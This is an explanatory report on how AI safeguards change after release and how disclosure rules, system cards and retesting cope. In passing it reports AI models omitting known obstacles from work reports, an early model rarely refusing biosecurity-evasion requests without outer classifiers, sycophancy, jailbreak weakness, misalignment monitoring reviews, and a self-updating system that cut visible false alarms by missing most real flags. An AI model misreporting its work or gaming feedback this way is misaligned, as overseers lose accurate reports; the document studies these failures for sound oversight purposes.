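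Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the company can make it more cautious with people it has flagged as potentially high risk. For them, the model refuses a wider range of requests on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. People who do not know they have been flagged can hardly dispute the decision. Some access instead depends on trust. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

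### Fixing the model or the product

OpenAI knew of several faults in GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol when it released them on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's own list. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing.

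OpenAI dealt with the second fault partly outside the model. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions are quick to add and easy to remove, and OpenAI disclosed them at launch, but they exist only in Codex. A company that builds its own coding tool on GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same weights without them, so its customers may receive reports that leave out more.

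This makes it harder to say who is accountable for the fault. OpenAI trained the model and knows about the problem, but the other company controls the prompt that could correct it. If OpenAI rewrites the Codex instructions for some other reason, such as to shorten them, the omissions could return there too, so whoever makes that edit needs to know what the instructions are for.

An outside test of the same model shows how one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions that had the same underlying model but different safeguards switched on. Every version refused a series of requests about evading biological screening when all the safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused them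 when the outer classifiers were off.

SecureBio reported this weakness, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A tester who saw only the complete product would have found nothing wrong. The weakness would have mattered if OpenAI had later loosened the classifiers, because little else would have stopped the requests. A company that plans to start with strict filters and relax them later therefore needs to know how the model behaves without them.

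### When the customer writes the policy

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the downloadable classifier that applies a customer's own policy. It is a public counterpart to Safety Reasoner, and anyone may use and modify it for free. The customer decides what to do with each result. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find reviews that look fake.

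Nobody at OpenAI approves these policies. Customers can run the model on their own computers, so OpenAI may never learn that a policy exists or has changed. Customers are responsible for testing changes, giving notice of them and keeping records, and they can undo a change by sending the model the old text.

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so a customer can check it when a verdict looks wrong. OpenAI measured accuracy by giving the model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. By that measure, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. But OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Customers can't tell from either finding how the model will handle their own wording. They have good reason to test that separately,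 because guardrails in Li and colleagues' experiment kept applying rules that the researchers had deleted.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a customer uses a policy written by the model's developer. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A company that pastes in these rules did not write them, but it chose them and can edit them. If OpenAI later improves the rules, the company's copy stays the same until someone there replaces it.

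### How Uber releases a new policy

Pal and colleagues describe the most complete release procedure among these companies. The details explain why each step is there.

Each assistant at Uber has four lists that set out what users may and may not ask for, and what the assistant may and may not reply. When staff put a policy into service, the system copies the lists into a snapshot, which later edits to the originals do not affect. The same snapshot passes through every stage, so the reviewer approves the exact text that goes live. xAI lacked this assurance in July 2025, when an update combined the running prompt with instructions that the company had meant to retire.

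A candidate must reach set thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed separately on the clear-cut cases, the attacks and the real traffic. One that stops more attacks by turning away ordinary customers should therefore fail.

Uber also tries to keep its test results from being misleading. It sets aside the examples that prompted a change, along with near-copies and other messages from the same attack campaign. It also limits how much each source contributes so that no one person dominates the sample. Real messages arrive without correct labels, so a stronger model judges them without seeing what the guardrail decided. Uber uses another independent check before counting results where the model and guardrail disagree, and for a sample of cases where they agree.

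While the candidate policy runs in shadow mode, staff compare its decisions with those of the current policy. Disagreements show which decisions to examine, but either policy could be wrong. If the candidate fails at any stage, the company keeps or restores the old snapshot.

Setting the thresholds involves a choice about policy as well as quality. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues revised a list twice and scored each version on a part of their benchmark they had not used to develop it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. After the second revision, the share of bad requests that got through fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocked rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. They tested each version on different examples, so part of the change may be due to chance. If the change is real, whether the third version counts as an improvement depends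 on the thresholds. Pal and colleagues do not publish Uber's thresholds or report how many candidates have failed.

A new entry in the central list of known attacks protects every assistant quickly, but an entry that is too broad would spread just as quickly. Pal and colleagues do not say whether a new entry first goes through each assistant's own tests, so the procedure may also have a gap.

### The companies' promises compared

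xAI's promises of May 2025 and OpenAI's of the same month cover some of the same steps as Uber's procedure.

| Step | Uber's guardrail policies | xAI's promises for Grok's prompt | OpenAI's process for ChatGPT model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Thresholds on three sets of examples | None mentioned | Standard tests, safety tests and expert trials |
| Approval | Independent reviewer for every activation | Review that employees cannot bypass | Explicit approval of the model's behaviour for each launch |
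| Trial on live traffic | Shadow mode, then a limited rollout | None mentioned | A/B test, sometimes an early opt-in version |
| Public notice | None described | Prompts on GitHub | Announcement with known limitations |
| Way back | Previous snapshot | Not covered; xAI restored the old prompt in May | Previous model, in about 24 hours in April 2025 |

Uber has strong internal controls, but outsiders see little of them. xAI promised to let the public see every prompt but didn't commit to any tests. Publishing a policy helps attackers somewhat. Pal and colleagues had several AI models attack Uber's guardrail with different amounts of inside knowledge, and reading the exact lists helped them most. Even then, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of attacks from the most capable attacker, compared with at least 90% in the other conditions. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, so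 determined people might do better. Still, openness seems to add only modest risk, and in February 2025 it let users find a bad instruction that xAI's staff had let through.

Shadow mode would probably have caught the May change to Grok. xAI could have run the altered prompt on a few hundred real posts, without publishing the replies, and seen South Africa come up in conversations about software. Shadow mode takes more computation for a chatbot than for Uber's guardrail, which outputs a single token, because the company has to generate each reply twice, but a sample of replies is enough. The check works only if nobody can skip it, as someone skipped xAI's review.

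The same step would have helped less with GPT-4o. OpenAI did try that update on real users, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. But it didn't have a measure of sycophancy or a rule for what to do when expert testers disagree with the metrics. Uber's thresholds have the same limitation, because a candidate can pass all of them and still be worse in a way nobody thought to measure.

OpenAI's commitments are also weakest for the changes it can make fastest. They cover new versions of a model, which take a long time to train and about a day to withdraw. In these accounts, the company has made no comparable public promise about the policies that Safety Reasoner reads or the instructions in Codex, either of which an employee could change in an afternoon.

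## Model cards, system cards and the reports the law requires

When an OpenAI employee edits the policy that Safety Reasoner uses, the model's system card does not change. Buyers, researchers and officials still read the card, but some of its statements are now wrong. Other statements may still be right, because they don't all depend on the safeguards in the same way.

### The statements that go out of date

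A refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a system turned down, can go out of date whenever the prompt, a filter or a guardrail changes. When Uber added a list of forbidden topics, for example, its guardrail caught more off-topic requests but also blocked more legitimate messages. A card with the earlier figures would have understated both effects.

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that defeat the safeguards. Small changes in this rate matter more than they seem to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 50 attempts, that is 39.5% when $p$ is 1% and 63.6% when $p$ is 2%. If the rate rises from 1% to 2% and the card still gives 1%, readers who rely on it will underestimate an attacker's chance of succeeding within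 50 attempts by about 24 percentage points. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figures will differ.

A statement of intended use can stay accurate after the assistant's policy is rewritten. If someone deletes the rule against medical topics, "For customer support, not medical advice" still describes what the developer wants, but nothing now stops the assistant from giving medical advice.

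Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The developer usually describes it in words, such as "low", after weighing all the other results, so a reader can't recalculate it when one of those results changes. The judgement may still be correct after the removal of a filter that duplicated another, but wrong after a slight change to the one filter it depended on. For the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, any judgement of low risk depended on the outer classifiers, but the refusal rate of the complete product did not show this.

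### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card would give the model's version and date, intended uses, test data, results and known limits. Their main concern was fairness, so they asked developers to report results by group instead of as one average.

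"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two example cards, one of them for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. That card compared two versions of the classifier and showed that the older one did badly on comments containing certain words for gay people. So one of the first model cards documented an update to what would now count as a safeguard. The update was easy to document because the classifier was the whole product, and one version number identified it.

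The parts of a chatbot change separately, so a system card has to identify the version of each one. Cards from 2025 did this only in part. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave Opus 4's results on harmful requests both with and without extra protections called ASL-3 safeguards, which showed readers how much those protections added. But "ASL-3" is a tier of protection, not a version, so someone reading the card a year later can't tell from the label whether the same classifiers are still running.

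OpenAI did better at recording a later change. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It then published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that compared the new model with the 15 August version on the same tests. This gave readers the dated versions and repeated tests they need, but the addendum came out on 27 October, more than three weeks after users had started using the new model.

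The company's 2026 documents follow the same pattern, with a separate safety report for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6. The company issues a new document for each new model but has no obvious place to describe a new filter policy.

Measurements of company practice also centre on the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The criteria in its first edition, in 2023, included whether a company explained how it numbers versions, kept a change log for the model, and had a policy for retiring old models. A company could do well on all of these without mentioning filters. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell from 58 to about 40, and disclosure of how people use models after release and with what effects was among the weakest areas. The researchers had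 made the questions harder and added new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

Evidence about prompts and filters is therefore mostly anecdotal, and it is discouraging that Willison could not find a particular line in Grok's published prompts.

### Update opacity

Even a complete change log might not help the people who rely on a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) takes up a problem that Hatherley had defined a year earlier. Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why it gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Suppose the ride-hailing company's assistant refuses a refund that it would have granted last week for an identically worded complaint. A support worker who can't explain the difference to the customer has this problem.

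Ferrario and Hatherley widen the definition from models to systems, so a changed threshold, interface or review procedure counts if it alters the outputs or how users should interpret them. They say users need to understand enough to identify what changed, tell others and act on it, but don't need a full causal account.

Sometimes the information does not exist because nobody logged the change or kept the old version, as can happen with per-request filter settings on Microsoft's platform. In other cases it exists but the user can't get it, perhaps because it is deep in technical documentation, split between departments, or impossible to look up in the time available. The user may also receive information that is too technical or too abstract to use. For example, if Sangfor sent a bank the new values of all 1.7 billion weights in its guardrail, the bank would have all the information but still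 couldn't tell what the change meant.

People who work with a system learn by experience when to trust it. After an update, their experience is of the earlier version, and they may not know that the system has changed.

LiSA can write up to three general rules a day, or more than a thousand a year, and support staff notified of every one would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that such overload is itself a failure of transparency. They also reject silence, which leaves people relying on outdated experience, and a ban on updates, which lets a system fall behind as conditions change. Someone therefore has to select the changes that matter to users and announce those.

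### A threshold for telling people

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider make most of this selection before release. It would choose the properties that make the system trustworthy in its setting, such as accuracy, security or effective human oversight, and a way to measure each. The measurements at time $t$ form a list, $\mathbf{m}(t) = (m_1(t), \dots, m_n(t))$.

The provider then sorts the possible results into a few levels. An update that moves the system to a different level calls for escalation, which may mean repair, a return to the old version or a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a sliding scale because small fluctuations don't keep triggering reviews. However, a system near the boundary between two levels would still trigger them each time it crossed.

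The disclosure rule is for updates that leave the system on the same level. If $t_0$ is the time of deployment and $t_i$ the time of an update, the provider must disclose the update when

$$\Delta\bigl(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)\bigr) > \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far the system has moved from its state at deployment, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the provider sets for each use. The simplest $\Delta$ is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes.

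This example applies the rule to the ride-hailing company's guardrail, using invented numbers. The company lets the guardrail keep running as long as each measure stays below 10%, and it sets $\epsilon$ at 4 percentage points.

| Measure (invented figures) | At deployment | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Legitimate messages blocked, all customers | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
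| Legitimate messages blocked, customers not writing in English | 4.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Total change since deployment | – | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

Neither update comes near the 10% limit. Update 1 needs no notice, and update 2 does.

Update 2 differs from update 1 by only 3 points, so a company that compared each version with the previous one, as Sangfor's deployment rule does, would have reported nothing. Comparing each version with the one originally deployed catches slow drift that no single update reveals.

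The result also depends on what the company chose to measure. Without the row for customers who don't write in English, the total after update 2 would be 2 points and the company wouldn't have to notify anyone, even though those customers are the ones who would notice the change.

Ferrario and Hatherley's example has the same weakness. In it, a system advises emergency doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley treat this as a change that should lead to a notice, but under their rule it would do so only if the provider had thought to track recommendations by age.

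When the rule requires a notice, its content and form depend on the reader. Doctors would see a short banner on the triage screen, with the date and a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Auditors would get the test results and the reasons for the update. Separate notices are especially useful for changes to safeguards, because publicly announcing that a filter has become weaker also helps attackers. The ride-hailing company could tell its support staff and auditors without telling the public.

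The strongest argument for the rule is accountability. Suppose that four days after the update, the stroke system wrongly advises waiting and the patient gets worse. The doctor on duty didn't know that the system had changed, yet the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Under the rule, the provider would have sent a notice and the hospital would have acknowledged it. If the change fell below the threshold, the provider would have a record of deciding that the change didn't matter, and would have to defend that decision.

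However, the provider sets $\epsilon$, and a provider that dislikes sending notices can set it high. The rule also never resets the baseline. Once the ride-hailing company's guardrail has moved 5 points, every later update requires a notice unless it brings the guardrail back towards its original state, so the overload of notices returns. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such notices help people use a changed system well.

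### The EU's Safety and Security Model Report

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* accept a similarly structured duty with a vaguer threshold. The chapter covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Signing is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may meet the underlying duties in the EU AI Act by other means. Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the institute's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

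Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The report covers much more of the safety policy than a typical system card. The signatory must list the topics the model should refuse, provide the system prompt, describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and compare the model's risks after mitigation with its risks at full capability. It must also justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

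The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents, but they do not include a weaker safeguard.

Loosening a filter can still require a company to update its justification. The Code lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" among its examples of safety mitigations, so the justification clearly covers filters. For the company's overall safety framework, which is a separate document, the Code names mitigations that become "materially less effective" as a reason for a fresh assessment. If the company listed "the biology filter is off or below its tested setting" among the conditions that would defeat its justification, then loosening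 the filter requires an update. If it described those conditions vaguely, it is less clear when it must update.

A small change may not undermine the claim that the risk is acceptable, because signatories must build in a safety margin that already allows for safeguards failing or being switched off. A stricter filter doesn't undermine that claim either, though it makes some of the report's figures wrong and blocks more legitimate users.

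The deadline depends on the kind of change. For a deliberate change to a model, the company must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report "before the change is made available on the market". In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Signatories agree to assess the software around a model where it affects the risk, and to interpret the Code by its purpose of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a company that loosens a filter in a separate program should still have to assess the change in advance. The company could argue that it may report afterwards, because the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, and it has changed only the system around the model.

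The company must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of confirming it, along with a changelog explaining what changed and why. It can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company that changed only its filters might claim this exemption.

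The public sees less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "as necessary". A separate chapter on transparency lets businesses that build on a model request its documentation, which they should normally receive within 14 days. Providers must keep that documentation current, but safeguards aren't among the categories the Future of Life Institute lists for it, which include licensing, architecture, training data and energy use.

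### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers the most advanced models, leaves more of the decision to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The reporting duties are now in effect, according to the National Law Review.

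AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

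The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its own method for deciding when a modification is big enough to report. The developer must follow that framework, so it can't quietly apply a looser test later. But it may write a test that covers only new training. The statute gives some support for that reading. Its examples of modifications, in the definition of how to count the computing power used to develop a model, are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both forms of training.

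Other duties could apply indirectly when a company changes a filter. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that had promised a particular filter in its framework would therefore have to keep the filter or explain its removal. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. If a company weakens a filter but leaves a system card online that cites the filter as a safeguard, it seems to be an open question whether the company is still making that statement. The law also excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A dated card explicitly limited to the launch version would be easier to defend than one written in the present tense.

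SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the failures at xAI and OpenAI in 2025 came close to that scale.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger for a new transparency report as California's law and leaves the same phrase undefined. It also requires large developers to publish their own test for when that phrase applies.

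New York differs in that its Department of Financial Services might specify when a change to a safeguard makes a model "substantially modified". The department has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

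States may add more rules of this kind, or Congress may override them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a September 2026 order in which California's governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. A federal law might not settle what "substantially modified" means either. Anthropic has proposed a national requirement that uses the same phrase, under which developers would update system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model.

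### Three changes and what each would trigger

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and is subject to both state laws. Its safeguards could change because an employee loosens a filter threshold, a guardrail retrains itself every night, or a customer writes its own policy.

| Change | EU Model Report | SB 53 and RAISE transparency report | Ferrario and Hatherley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
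| Employee loosens a threshold | Update if the justification relied on the old setting | New report only if the developer's own test covers filters | Notice if the measured change exceeds $\epsilon$ |
| Guardrail retrains nightly | Update once the justification no longer holds; no fixed baseline | Probably none | Notice when total change since deployment exceeds $\epsilon$ |
| Customer writes its own policy | None for a single customer | None | Notice only if someone measures that customer's system |

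Whether the developer has to report the first change depends on what the filter blocks. If it blocks help with biological weapons, the developer probably has to tell the AI Office. If it blocks insults or bad medical advice, the change is unlikely to affect systemic or catastrophic risk, and the developer can make it without updating any of these reports.

Nightly retraining fits the legal triggers badly because each trigger depends on a distinct event. The guardrail barely changes on any one night, so nobody has reasonable grounds to think that the justification has failed, but after six months it may have failed anyway. The developer could reduce this problem by including a limit on total change since release in the conditions in its Model Report. The Code also requires a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which could include a description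 of the retraining process. Under the state laws, a small separate guardrail isn't a frontier model, and retraining it doesn't change the frontier model's weights. A developer could still choose to include guardrails in its own test for substantial modification. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the Code and SB 53, suggests that one framework could set a limit on total change for both Europe and California.

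These duties apply least to policies written by customers. The ride-hailing company has not trained a frontier model, so it owes no report under SB 53 or RAISE when it rewrites its assistant's rules. The developer might have to update its EU report if many customers changed how they used the model, since the Code gives a material change in use as one example of when to update. But the developer would first have to learn of the change, and it may have no way to do so with a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A separate test in EU guidance determines whether a customer's changes can give it the duties of a model provider. Only the company can tell passengers or support staff that it has changed the refund rules, and unless it meets that test, none of these reporting rules requires it to tell them.

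## What tests done before release still show after a change

A company that loosens a filter may have to give a regulator an updated risk report, but often only if the change undermines the reasoning in the old one. To judge whether it does, the company needs to know which of its earlier test results still hold. A new filter setting doesn't affect tests of what the model can do without restrictions, but almost any change can invalidate tests of what gets past the model and its safeguards together.

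### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what new models can do. One of its tests, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

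AISI points out in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect public deployment, because it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

This result will hold however OpenAI changes its filters. If the company loosens its cyber filter, GPT-6.2 Astra will be just as able to break into such a network, and the result will matter more because the filter will block fewer requests. But the test can't measure how often an ordinary user would get help with such an attack, before or after the change. Other cyber results have the same limitation, because evaluators normally run these tests without the safeguards that ship with a model, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity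 incidents* (2026) notes.

A model's own refusals are less likely than its capabilities to stay the same after a change. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks asking for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. Changing a filter outside the model would not affect that training, but a new system prompt might weaken its effect. The 91.5% figure also doesn't apply to every user, because the model refuses more often for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

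Test results for the complete system are the least likely to stay valid after a change. For example, the perfect refusal score in SecureBio's test of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would no longer have been valid once OpenAI relaxed the outer classifiers.

| What the test measures | Example | After someone loosens a filter | What else makes the result out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | AISI's network test | Still holds | New weights, better tools, more computing power |
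| What the model refuses by itself | OpenAI's jailbreak test | Still holds | New weights, a new system prompt, new jailbreaks |
| What gets past the complete system | SecureBio's test with everything on | Needs repeating | Almost any change |

Even a capability result holds only under the conditions of the test. AISI has found that an agent's measured capability changes when evaluators let it use more computing power. If a deployer gives an agent more computing power than the evaluators did, the system may therefore be more capable than the test report shows, even with the same weights and filters.

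Customers who download a model can also change its weights. AISI studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, and this might undo the filtering. A customer who fine-tunes a model should treat the developer's test results as describing a different model.

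### What a low-risk verdict rests on

An overall judgement of risk usually combines capability results with evidence about safeguards, so the weight given to each matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It makes separate claims about what the models can do covertly and how well monitoring and other measures would limit the harm.

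Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the report.

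If Anthropic weakened one of its monitors, METR's conclusion would lose little support, because it did not depend much on the monitors. A new model that was much better at acting undetected would remove the main reason for the conclusion, and this could happen soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A verdict based on what models cannot do may therefore become outdated even if no safeguard changes, and evaluators may not notice.

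### The cost of testing again

When a result needs repeating, the cost depends mostly on how rare the failures are. Suppose that a support assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of test prompts, and the company wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate to 1%. If $p_1$ is the old rate and $p_2$ the new one, the standard formula for the number of prompts each version needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

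The first $z$ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The second is 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (its "power"). With these numbers,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.004975 + 0.0099)}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

That many prompts yield only about 24 harmful answers from the old version and 47 from the new one, and the comparison depends on those few answers. Smaller changes require far more prompts to detect because the formula for the number of prompts divides by the square of the difference.

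| Rise in harmful answers | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | About 860 |
| 0.5% to 1% | About 4,700 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | About 86,000 |

A dozen runs can establish that a model is able to do something, whereas establishing that a safeguard rarely fails takes thousands. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is enough for 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is above 78%.

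The company has to test the original and six updated versions, which takes about 33,000 answers. If it runs the old version again alongside each new one, it needs about 56,000. One person reading 33,000 answers at one minute each would need about 14 working weeks.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If six updates are all harmless and the tests are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look harmful. The company can reduce that chance to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence each time, but it must then test each version on about 7,200 prompts.

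The company can test with fewer prompts if it gives both versions the same ones and counts only those where the result differs. In the best case, when every prompt that failed before still fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, this doesn't reduce the number needed. AISI also offers a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimates are precise enough.

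A language model can grade the answers instead of a person, but grading errors can increase the number of prompts the company needs. If the model catches every harmful answer but also marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful, its mistakes outnumber the harmful answers from the old version, and the company needs about 11,000 prompts per version instead of 4,700.

No company is likely to repeat the release tests every time a safeguard changes if it changes every day. LiSA can write new rules each night, and retesting it that often would require 1.7 million test answers a year. Self-updating safeguards therefore need a check that takes less testing and runs automatically on each change.

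### Akhtyamov's admission gate

An admission gate is an automatic test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. Sangfor's deployment rule for its retrained guardrail is one example. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) measured a gate's effect by running the same self-updating system with and without one.

Akhtyamov's system can change an agent's harness, which consists of its instructions, its rules for calling tools and the ready-made checks it combines. It cannot change the model's weights. A supervisor can read an edit to the harness, see the reason and the test result, and reverse it. Nobody can break a change in weights down into named edits like that. Because of this restriction, the system can't learn anything that instructions and checks cannot express.

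The setting is a simulated compliance queue at a lender. Each alert concerns an owner whose name matches something such as an official designation, a political post or bad press. The agent flags the case if that kind of match counts and the owner's stake is at least 25%, and otherwise clears it. Partway through each run, the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
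- Some kinds of match no longer count.
- The threshold applies to the owner's effective stake through a chain of companies. Someone who owns 50% of a firm that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second firm.

After each reinterpretation, the old harness flags too many cases, and a program starts proposing edits. Akhtyamov tried each kind of reinterpretation ten times at each of three levels of severity, for 90 runs in total.

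The gate tests every proposed edit on past cases and applies two conditions. The edit must reduce the type of error that prompted it by more than chance would explain. Let $n_k$ be the number of past cases in which that error is possible, $b$ the number that the edit corrects, and $c$ the number that it newly gets wrong. The improvement is $\hat g = (b-c)/n_k$, and the gate requires

$$\hat g - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n_k^2} - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n_k^3}} > 0$$

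The edit also must not introduce errors in more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. The limit is above zero because the simulation flips 2% of outcomes at random, so almost any useful edit turns a few correct answers into wrong ones by chance.

The gate records each change before it takes effect, and it also records the edits it rejects. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who later removes or reorders a record leaves a visible break. The record also lists who deployed the change, which in the simulation was the gate itself. A lender that wants a person's name there would have to add an approval step.

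In the comparison system, the same program could make any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest batch of cases.

| Over 90 runs | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on held-out past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

### Why visible errors mislead

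The ungated system failed because analysts see a much larger share of false alarms than of missed flags. They review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared cases, so they notice every false alarm but only about one in 20 missed flags. If an edit removes 50 false alarms and causes 500 missed flags, the analysts see 50 fewer false alarms and about 25 more missed flags, so the edit looks like an improvement.

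For a program that learns from such feedback, the easiest way to avoid false alarms is to stop raising alarms. In the medium-severity runs where some matches no longer counted, the ungated system reduced false alarms to 2.0%, as low as a perfect update would have, but it missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. While adapting, it made more errors than the old harness would have made if the lender had left it in place.

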